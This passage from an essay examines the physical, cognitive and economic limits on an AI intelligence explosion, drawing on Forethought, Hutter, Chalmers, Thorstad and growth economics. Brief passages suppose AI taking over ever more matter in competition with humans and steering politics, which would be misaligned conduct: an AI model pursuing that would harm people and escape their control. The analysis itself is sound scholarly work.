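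The twelve orders of magnitude are an estimate, not a physical limit like Landauer's. The first five depend on the guess about GPT-6, and would have been three if that guess had been $10^{27}$ and everything else had stayed the same. The rest come from a judgement about how far brains fall short of an ideal learner that nobody has seen, and the range for that gap spans a factor of a million.

The estimate for chips rests more directly on physics. Forethought rounds Landauer's limit to $3\times10^{20}$ bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least 8 bits, and Forethought allows 10 to cover the intermediate steps. That gives $3\times10^{19}$ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude more than current chips achieve. Forethought rounds this down to 6. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the present kind of chip can achieve only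 about two of these orders of magnitude.

Ten erasures is optimistic, because an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of gates, most of which discard information. A chip that needed only ten erasures would already be largely reversible. Without that reversibility, the room for improvement is one or two orders of magnitude smaller, while a fully reversible chip would have more than 6.5 orders of magnitude of room.

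Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the light the Sun emits, instead of the tiny part that reaches Earth, would multiply it by another billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude.

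An intelligence explosion in software alone could therefore increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Adding better chips makes it 18, adding all the solar energy available on Earth makes it 23, and adding the whole Sun makes it 32, or about 106 doublings.

Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought accepts that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit. A trillionfold increase in effective compute would give an AI developer the equivalent of a trillion times as much of today's computing, but this is a measure of input and not of how much more capable the resulting system would be.

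### Forty-four doublings to the Sun

People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, counting all the fuel they burn. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives a lower figure of 12 trillion, but the difference is less than one doubling. The Sun emits $3.8\times10^{26}$ watts, which is about $1.9\times10^{13}$ times current use, or about 44 doublings. Energy use would equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,540 years if it grew 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, and in about 44 years if it doubled every year.

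| Energy supply | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | $7\times10^{15}$ | 8 | 300 | 8 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | $2\times10^{17}$ | 13 | 470 | 13 |
| The Sun | $3.8\times10^{26}$ | 44 | 1,540 | 44 |
| All stars in the Milky Way | $4\times10^{37}$ | 81 | 2,800 | 81 |
| All stars in reachable galaxies | $4\times10^{46}$ | 111 | 3,900 | 111 |

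The figure for land comes from Do the Math, physicist Tom Murphy's blog, and assumes solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into useful energy. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase comes to about 60,000 trillion watts, which is more than eight times Murphy's 7,000 trillion and roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

Heat would become a problem on Earth long before energy use matched the Sun's output. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a planet 78% hotter radiates ten times as much. But energy use that grows by 2.3% a year, the rate Murphy used, also rises about tenfold every century. Once waste heat outweighs sunlight, the Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 78% every century to radiate the extra heat. If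 energy use kept growing this fast, water at the surface would boil in a little over 400 years, and the surface would be as hot as the Sun's in 1,000, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*. Fusion power would not help, since it produces heat as well.

Slower growth only postpones this. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) modelled Earth-like planets whose energy use grows by about 1% a year. They found that such planets would probably stop being habitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from the planet or its star. Growth of 1% a year for 1,000 years multiplies energy use by about 21,000. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the same increase in a little over 14 years. A civilisation could avoid this limit by moving its heavy industry into space, though, because the limit applies to energy use on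 a planet.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how such a civilisation might capture the Sun's output with a swarm of orbiting mirrors made from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, provides about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They assume that the system converts a third of the sunlight it collects into usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into launching material, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Each new collector powers more mining, so on these assumptions Mercury is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

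The collecting area doubles about every seven months on average, faster than the fastest column in the table. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as each generation of machines can build a larger one. Their important assumption is that machines can do every part of the job. They call their method "exploratory engineering", meaning working out what known physics permits. They acknowledge that it is much harder to say when or whether anyone could build such things.

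### Growth at the speed of light

Nobody could meet the dates in the last two rows of the table. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilization could not harness all its starlight within 2,800 years, let alone 81.

Nothing travels faster than light. A civilisation that expands from one place for $t$ years can therefore occupy at most a sphere of radius $ct$, with a volume of $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi(ct)^3$. The growth rate of this volume is

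$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

Expansion through space allows a maximum growth rate of 30% a year after ten years, 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. Exponential growth needs a constant rate, so at any rate it eventually exceeds what expansion through space allows.

Suppose a civilisation has just captured the Sun's entire energy output and wants its supply to grow by 2% a year. This part of the galaxy has about four stars in every thousand cubic light years. Even if ships travelled at the speed of light, needed no time to set up, and found every star as bright as the Sun (most are much dimmer), demand would overtake supply after about 800 years. If demand doubled every year, supply would fall short immediately. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, and demand would reach 18 times the Sun's output by the time a ship got there.

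Growth with the cube of time can continue forever only if there is always more space to reach, and in the standard model of cosmology the reachable space is limited. Distant galaxies are moving away from ours because space is expanding, and dark energy makes the expansion speed up. Distances between galaxies not bound together by gravity will eventually double every 12 billion years. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away.

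That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe, and between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates that radio signals from Earth will ever pass about $2\times10^{21}$ stars, which is within Ord's range. The sphere is shrinking by about one part in five billion of its volume each year, so about three galaxies a year move out of reach. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will still be within reach.

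A civilisation travelling at light speed could reach half of these galaxies within 30 billion years. If it began with the Sun's output and ended with the light of 10 billion galaxies, its energy supply would grow by an average of 0.00000015% a year.

Starlight gives only a rough limit on the available energy. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. But 98% of all matter is either dark matter or gas so thin that it may be useless. These corrections could move the limit by several orders of magnitude in either direction, but it would still be finite.

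Starting the expansion would take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine self-copying probes that weigh 30 grams, a figure they chose partly because a one-gram acorn can build a large structure out of sunlight and soil. A fixed launcher powered by the Sun would accelerate the probes, which would carry rockets only for slowing down. In the design that needs the most energy, each probe weighs 15 tonnes with its fusion fuel and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Sending two of these to each of 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output.

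The six-hour figure assumes a tiny payload. With a 500-tonne machine, closer to a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980, the same launch takes 11,400 years of the Sun's output. That is 17 million times as much energy, but the increase hardly matters to a project that will last billions of years.

The speed of the probes matters more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light can reach about 116 million bright galaxies, compared with 4.1 billion at 99%. They assume that the probes coast, which means the expansion of space gradually slows them. Ord points out that coasting can reduce the distance a probe reaches by up to half, and that stopping along the way to accelerate again would avoid most of this loss.

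### Endless thought on finite energy

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that life could continue, and go on thinking, forever on a finite store of energy by adapting to lower and lower temperatures. He made this argument before anyone knew that the expansion of the universe was accelerating.

Landauer's limit makes the idea easy to illustrate, although Dyson used a scaling law of his own. The minimum energy for a thought falls with temperature. Suppose that a civilisation has the same number of thoughts in every era, and that each era is half as warm as the last. If the first era uses one unit of energy, the total is

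$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

This is the sum behind Chalmers's singularity, but here it fits infinitely many thoughts into a finite amount of energy, and the eras get longer instead of shorter. Dyson thought even communication between galaxies might continue. He told Web of Stories in an interview that messages would arrive at an ever-lower rate, but people with unlimited time could wait for them.

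Dyson assumed an "open" universe that expands forever and in which the most distant visible point keeps receding, so that new galaxies always come into view. He admitted a philosophical bias in favour of such a universe, which the evidence at the time didn't exclude. He also assumed that protons never decay. Noyes and Lindesay (2005), in *Scientific Eschatology*, add that his most optimistic scenario treats life as a matter of structure, so that it could continue in something other than flesh and blood.

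In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. An accelerating universe has a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach a given observer. Quantum theory implies that this horizon gives off faint radiation, so the temperature of empty space will stop falling at about $3\times10^{-30}$ kelvin. Space is now at 2.7 kelvin, so its temperature can halve only about 100 more times. After that, every era uses as much energy as the one before, and any finite store runs out. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that living things would also have nowhere colder to send their waste heat.

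Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, worked out how much computing this leaves. They imagined machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning all the matter they find into radiation and beaming it home. The machines can go only halfway to the horizon, because energy sent from further away would never arrive. That restricts them to an eighth of the volume, and the expansion of space takes away seven-eighths of the energy on the journey back. About $3.5\times10^{67}$ joules get home. At the minimum temperature, erasing a bit costs $2.6\times10^{-53}$ joules, so the total for all future time is

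$$\frac{3.5\times10^{67}}{2.6\times10^{-53}} \approx 1.35\times10^{120}\ \text{bits}$$

This is close to the $10^{120}$ operations that the whole universe can have performed since the Big Bang, according to Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), though the match may be a coincidence. Reaching it from a single bit takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at one doubling every 18 months. Krauss and Starkman therefore conclude that Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) cannot last longer than that for any civilisation.

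Reversible computing lets a computer take more steps, but it doesn't allow infinitely many different thoughts. A computer with finite memory has only finitely many states. If it runs forever by fixed rules, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there.

To get anywhere near the total, a civilisation would have to store its energy, wait for space to cool, and then compute very slowly. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years space will be a trillion times colder than it is now, so the same energy would allow a trillion times as many erasures. He adds that hardware may never work at such temperatures, and that Bennett and others have questioned whether waiting would help.

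All this depends on what dark energy is. Cosmologists describe it with a number $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and the standard model sets $w$ at exactly −1. If $w$ is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only finitely many galaxies are reachable. Above −1/3 this limit disappears, and Ord thinks Dyson's plan might just work, although most matter may have decayed before anyone reaches it and other civilisations may have got there first. Below −1 the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and time may end on a definite date. Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements put $w$ within about 10% of −1 but couldn't yet exclude the alternatives. Even in the most favourable case, a civilisation's territory could expand no faster than light, so its growth would be endless but not exponential.

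### More value from the same atoms

A modern phone contains far less material than a 1960s computer and is far more useful. If gains like this never ended, economic output could grow forever on a fixed supply of matter and energy.

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tried to show how implausible this is by supposing that the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years. It would then be $3\times10^{70}$ times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so every atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that point in less than 250 years, and if it doubled every month, in less than 20. Karnofsky thinks growth is much more likely to slow down, to speed up and then hit a limit, or to end in a disaster.

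Some readers found the comparison between money and atoms unclear. Output measures value, which depends on how atoms are arranged rather than how many there are. There are far more possible arrangements than atoms. Just 300 bits can be arranged in $2\times10^{90}$ ways, so nobody could exhaust the possibilities in 8,200 years. In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* (2021), Karnofsky argues that so much growth would require almost unimaginable transformations, perhaps even a redesign of human experience.

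The critics are right that counting atoms can't prove that growth must end, but counting arrangements doesn't show that it can continue forever either. A civilisation can have only one arrangement of its atoms at a time, and nearly all the possible arrangements are worthless. For growth to continue at 2% a year, each year's arrangement has to be worth 2% more than the last. According to Lloyd's paper, a region with finite energy and volume has only finitely many distinguishable states. If each state has a definite, finite value, there is a maximum value, so growth must eventually stop.

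Official statistics are an exception. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing each year with the one before and linking the comparisons in a chain. An index of this kind can in principle drift upwards forever, even if the economy keeps returning to the same state.

Nobody knows the highest value an economy could reach. Some ways of getting more from the same energy have known limits. The 6.5 orders of magnitude that Forethought calculated for chip efficiency would support 2% annual growth in computing for about 750 years on a fixed supply of energy. The value of what the chips compute could keep rising after that, but there is no unit for measuring it. Suppose the best possible arrangement of the galaxy were worth $10^{700}$ times today's economy, a far larger number than Karnofsky's. An economy growing at 2% a year would reach that limit in about 81,000 years, and one that doubled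 every year would reach it in about 2,300.

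## Whether intelligence and its uses level off before the physical limits

Intelligence, or the things it is useful for, might level off well before the physical limits, which Forethought estimates leave room for about 32 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses tic-tac-toe as an example. The game has a perfect strategy that most children can learn, and more compute could not improve on it. In a world that simple, speed could explode but intelligence could not. The real world is far richer than tic-tac-toe, but it might still have a similar limit.

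### Faster thinking and better thinking

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, agrees with most of what Chalmers wrote about the singularity but thinks Chalmers avoided the question of what intelligence is. Hutter imagines a society of software minds ("insiders") running on increasingly powerful computers while ordinary humans ("outsiders") watch.

If the extra power speeds up the insiders and their simulated surroundings equally, the insiders notice only that the outside world seems to slow down, and nobody inside seems cleverer than before. If the extra power goes into adding more insiders, each one is no more intelligent than before. The larger society may invent more per year, and may even become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear tendency for bigger groups to make better decisions.

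The outsiders see minds get faster and perhaps better, then lose track of them. For a while they can record events and replay them in slow motion, but eventually their recorders can't keep up. What they do capture may look like static, since the insiders have good reasons to compress their data and perfectly compressed data looks random. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion could happen without anybody observing it. Chalmers is less sure, because he expects that some process would stay at its old speed and give the insiders something to compare themselves with, and that better algorithms would make differences they could notice.

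The outsiders' safety depends more on where the computing power comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, the computers keep improving but use a fixed amount of matter, and outsiders can watch from a distance. In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter, and outsiders have to compete for it with something more capable than they are.

### A measure of intelligence with a maximum

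Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His formal version gives an agent $\pi$ a score $V$ between 0 and 1 in every computable environment $\mu$, and takes a weighted average:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Simpler environments get larger weights $w_\mu$, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

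This maximum is partly an artefact of scoring every environment out of 1. A more informative result is that one theoretical agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, has the highest possible score. It would still rank highest after any rescaling that preserves the order. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but real machines could get closer and closer to it.

A chess player who could search every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, and no amount of intelligence could improve on that. Suppose perfect play counts as intelligence $I = 1$ and the best program at time $t$ has $I = t$. Intelligence then rises steadily and stops at 1. If we measure it as $1/(1-I)$ instead, it goes to infinity at $t = 1$, although the programs and their games are the same. Hutter finds the first scale more natural and doubts that the second describes a real explosion.

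Hutter thinks people are probably far below the upper limit of intelligence, but he can't rule out that they are already near-optimal at achieving goals. He points out that behaviour that seemed irrational has often turned out to be sensible once somebody identified the right goal. Chalmers replies that the space of possible computations is vast and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits.

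### The proportionality thesis

Intelligence could level off far below the physical limits if machines can't keep designing significantly better successors. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any percentage gain in intelligence brings at least as large a percentage gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. If the thesis holds, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor that is at least 10% more intelligent again. After 100 steps of 10%, intelligence has multiplied by about 14,000. Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail, with a gain of 10% followed by one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are.

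Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average person allowed Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. He says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

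The second objection is easier to answer, since a version of the argument that mentions only design ability avoids the confusion. But Thorstad points out that this version needs a different example, because it isn't obvious that Turing's computers could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

Chalmers's 2012 reply to his critics predates Thorstad's objection but answers a similar one from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for every step, so shrinking steps would make a premise false, not the reasoning invalid. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. He also argued that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods instead of just improving old ones. This gives a reason to hope that returns stay high,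 but not the evidence Thorstad asks for. Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument for the premise, and that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it.

He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could train better teachers than any existing teacher, and those teachers could train even better ones, so there should be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, perhaps because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because brains can absorb only so much. Defenders of the intelligence explosion have to explain why designing machines is different. One difference is that a designer can change the machine's capacity, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

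### What ten times the computing buys

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides the best-known evidence for diminishing returns. It estimates how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power in five fields, using records of both, some of which go back to the 1950s.

| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing |
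|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the true structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells, adjusted for drilling getting harder | 43 percentage points | 85% |

In every field, exponential growth in computing came with roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad treats this as a general pattern and concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would need computing to grow faster than exponentially.

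The evidence is better for some fields than for others. The chess figure is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase in computing that IBM's engineers expected when they planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov. The protein folding figure rests on five data points, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers Thompson and colleagues checked gave the amount of computing used. Software also improved over the same decades, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

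The choice of measure matters even more, because three of the five measures have a built-in limit. A forecast can't have an error below zero, a predicted protein can't match the real one by more than 100%, and a company can't strike oil in more than 100% of its wells. The best protein score had reached 92 by 2021. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing, another sixteenfold increase would bring it to 100. No system, however intelligent, could make exponential gains for long on measures like these.

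Elo ratings have no such limit, but they are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and one rated 800 points above, a hundred times as much. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four. Measured by odds instead of ratings, chess programs improved exponentially as computing grew exponentially, with each doubling of computing raising the odds by about 50%.

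Thompson and colleagues also fitted their data with a power law, in which performance is proportional to computing raised to an exponent. This fits Go better than the straight line does, proteins about equally well, and the other fields slightly worse. The exponents are small, between 0.02 and 0.11. For chess the exponent is 0.05, so doubling a program's rating would take about a million times as much computing. But the zero point of Elo ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing the result of any game.

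Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to propose a measure that shows consistent exponential gains. One such measure is the odds of winning at chess. Another could be the longest job a system can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A system that progresses from jobs of minutes to jobs of hours and then weeks has improved exponentially by this measure, although its score on any fixed test might rise by only a few points at a time. The measure should track something people care about, as it should for intelligence in general.

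None of the five fields measures the ability to design better AI, which is what the proportionality thesis concerns. Newer work on automated research is more relevant. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which draws partly on the group's own empirical studies, calls it "quite plausible" that AI systems would quickly leave human experts behind once they had automated all of AI research. This is a judgement about the future, but it shows that some researchers who know the recent evidence don't regard diminishing returns as decisive.

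### Problems that outgrow any computer

The work needed to solve some problems grows exponentially with their size. A chess program that considers ten moves at every turn must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. If each additional item in a problem doubles the work, Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude, or 106 doublings, would let a civilisation using the Sun's entire output handle 106 more items than today's computers can.

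The writer Ramez Naam considers what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind rose with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Naam concludes that there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

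Gwern Branwen, who quotes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that an AI could match its own intelligence just by copying itself, and that Naam has assumed a fixed amount of computing. The equation for effort and difficulty shows what happens without that assumption. If reaching level $I$ takes $I^2$ units of work in total, the next unit of intelligence costs about $2I$. A machine at level $I$ that works at rate $I$ therefore improves at

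$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{2I} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This is the basic growth equation with $a = -1$, so intelligence rises in a straight line. If the difficulty is exponential, so that level $I$ takes $e^I$ units of work, growth keeps slowing but has no ceiling.

If the total amount of work that can be done is finite, intelligence has a ceiling. With 32 orders of magnitude more work available, intelligence could increase by 16 orders of magnitude if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, but could reach only about 75 times its starting level if difficulty grows exponentially. Even 75 times is a lot if the starting level is a whole team of human researchers, though that depends on taking Naam's scale at face value.

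Branwen also thinks that complexity theory has much less bearing on practical problems than people assume. Its standard results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. For example, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for the travelling salesman problem, which is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. But researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a route through 1.9 million places that is within 0.05% of the best possible. Similarly, a medium-sized protein might have $10^{300}$ possible shapes, far too many to check, but programs now predict the right one well without checking them all.

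People can also change a problem instead of solving it. If a warehouse robot is worse than a person at finding its way around, the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

### Chaos

Approximation is less help with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size $\epsilon$ and doubles every $d$ days, it reaches a size $E$ that ruins the forecast after

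$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{E}{\epsilon}$$

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by 20 days, and measurements a trillion times more precise would extend it by 80. Forecasting a century ahead would need measurements about $10^{5500}$ times as precise, which nobody could make. If smaller disturbances also grow faster than larger ones, as they can in turbulent fluids, each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before, and there may be an absolute limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

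The limit on predicting chaotic systems is real and low, and better reasoning can't raise it. In an online discussion of Branwen's essay, a commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, accepted many of the replies to complexity arguments. The commenter thought AI might never be able to predict chaotic systems very well, but added that this wouldn't stop it from killing everyone.

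Control offers a way around some of these limits, an idea Branwen traces to a lecture von Neumann gave around 1950. Von Neumann expected people to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, nobody can calculate which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will be leaning a minute from now, but most people can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections. This kind of control needs only short forecasts, fast reactions and some way of pushing on the system. An AI that couldn't predict next year's politics might still be able to steer them, although it would have to contend with everyone else trying to do the same.

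### Facts that only experiments reveal

Some facts can't be worked out by thinking alone. If two theories predict the same results for every observation so far, no amount of intelligence is enough to tell from those observations which is true. Somebody has to make a new observation, and that can take time.

Hutter describes how an agent that speeds up while its environment does not gets more time to reflect but less new information per thought. Its decisions should improve, but he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, a one-hour chemical reaction would seem to last 114 years, and a five-year medical trial five million years.

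Greater intelligence does reduce the number of experiments needed. A better scientist learns more from old data and picks more revealing tests, and many copies of an AI could run different tests at the same time. Simulation can replace some experiments if the underlying laws are known. But simulation still depends on observation. Researchers score the protein programs, for example, against structures they have determined in the laboratory.

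Slow experiments delay progress but don't lower its final level. If every 10% improvement in AI required a one-year experiment, a thousandfold improvement would take 73 years. That is too slow for Chalmers's four-year timetable, but it would still be one of the fastest transformations in history.

Few people have studied how long particular inventions would take if AI labour were abundant. Epoch AI knows of only one public study that does this with explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's work on energy. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robots and found that it could double in size within weeks. Nobody has done the same for molecular nanotechnology or engineered pathogens, where experiments may matter much more.

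### When a small advantage is enough

Even when gains in ability diminish, they can still have large consequences. A runner can win a race by a hundredth of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can become very rich. Hutter similarly suggests that among agents close to the maximum on his bounded measure of intelligence, a tiny difference in score might determine which of them survives or holds power.

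Advantages also accumulate over repeated contests. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of a leading program from 2016. The difference gives the program an expected score of 94% per game and, if we ignore draws, a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

Animal brains are an example of how diminishing returns may still add up to large differences in power. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but humans have far more influence than cats over which other species survive.

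A small advantage in skill decides a contest only if the contest rewards skill, lasts long enough for the advantage to accumulate, and starts with the sides fairly even. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one has far more computing power. Luck can outweigh a small difference in skill, and so can a difference in resources. In chess, a beginner with a full set of pieces will beat a grandmaster who has only a king and a pawn.

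### Which of these limits would be low

Only two of the possibilities would put a low ceiling on intelligence in general. People might already be close to the best possible at achieving goals, or the gains from one generation of machines to the next might shrink as quickly as in Chalmers's series that ends at 21%. Chess and Go are evidence against the first possibility. The best programs in Thompson and colleagues' data are rated 665 points above the best human rating in chess and about 1,300 above the human champion in Go, so human experts were far below the best possible play in both games. But most of life is less tidy than a board game, and the ceiling could be lower in areas such as persuasion or politics. On the second possibility, nobody has measured how quickly gains would shrink over many generations of machines designing machines.

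The other limits are compatible with a high ceiling. Chaos restricts long-range prediction but not design. Exponential difficulty restricts exact solutions much more than good approximate ones, and the need for experiments slows progress.

Even if the quality of thought levelled off early, minds could still become faster and more numerous until computing power limited them. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which wouldn't require any ideas beyond the reach of those scientists.

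## Bottlenecks in research and production

Progress could slow for economic reasons long before it reached the limits of physics or intelligence. New ideas take more and more effort to find, and slow tasks can hold back the rest of the economy.

Economists have evidence for both effects but disagree about how much they would matter once machines did the research. In one simulation published in 2026, the economy reaches a singularity within six years. In another, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075.

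### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. It examines a range of industries, products and firms, and finds in every case that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the source of the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites against Bostrom. The average chip researcher now adds about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s, so research productivity halved about once a decade. But research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density.

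Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this ratio the return to research. If $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, then during steady growth the return is

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Returns to research can be measured by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio was about 5 for chips. It is much lower for the economy as a whole, and one common estimate is a third. With a ratio of a third, research effort has to grow by 6% a year for technology to grow by 2%.

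### When automated research outruns harder ideas

As long as people do the research, its growth depends on how many people a country can train and pay. Once machines do it, better technology can also mean more research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by $m$%. The standard equation for research is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $R$ is research effort, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The return to research $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$. If $R$ rises in proportion to $A^m$, the equation becomes

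$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+\lambda m-\beta}$$

This is the basic growth equation again, with $a = \lambda m - \beta$. It reaches infinity in finite time if $a$ is positive, which happens when

$$m\,r > 1$$

An explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, but the harder they get, the more each improvement in technology must add to research effort. If 1% more research effort improves technology by a third of a percent, a 1% improvement in technology has to add more than 3% to research effort. With the return that chips had, about 0.2% would be enough. If computers had done all the work of designing and making chips, and their contribution had risen in proportion to chip density, Moore's law would have accelerated even though each doubling was harder than the last. But chip research also needs factories and experiments, which don't multiply just because chips get denser.

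Better software, better chips and more chips could each feed back into AI research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements based on qualitative arguments. The two chip loops are also likely to be slower than the software loop, because each round requires building machines and factories before the next can start.

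### Unlimited software and 2% more output

A weak link can limit an economy even if ideas are plentiful. The size of the effect depends on how well tasks can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people use only about 5% more of it relative to the other, so they spend a smaller share of their income on it.

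Take an economy with two tasks, in quantities $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. When $\sigma = 0.5$, total output $Y$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{\alpha_1}{Y_1} + \frac{\alpha_2}{Y_2}$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ measure how important the tasks are. In a competitive market, the share of income that goes to task 1 is

$$s = \frac{\alpha_1 Y}{Y_1}$$

The first term on the right of the output equation is therefore equal to $s/Y$. If machines make the output of task 1 unlimited, this term disappears. Calling the new total $Y'$, we get

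$$\frac{1}{Y'} = \frac{1}{Y} - \frac{s}{Y} = \frac{1-s}{Y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{Y'}{Y} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this result to software, which accounts for about 2% of American output. If machines could do all of today's software work in unlimited quantities, total output would rise by about 2% (a factor of $1/0.98$).

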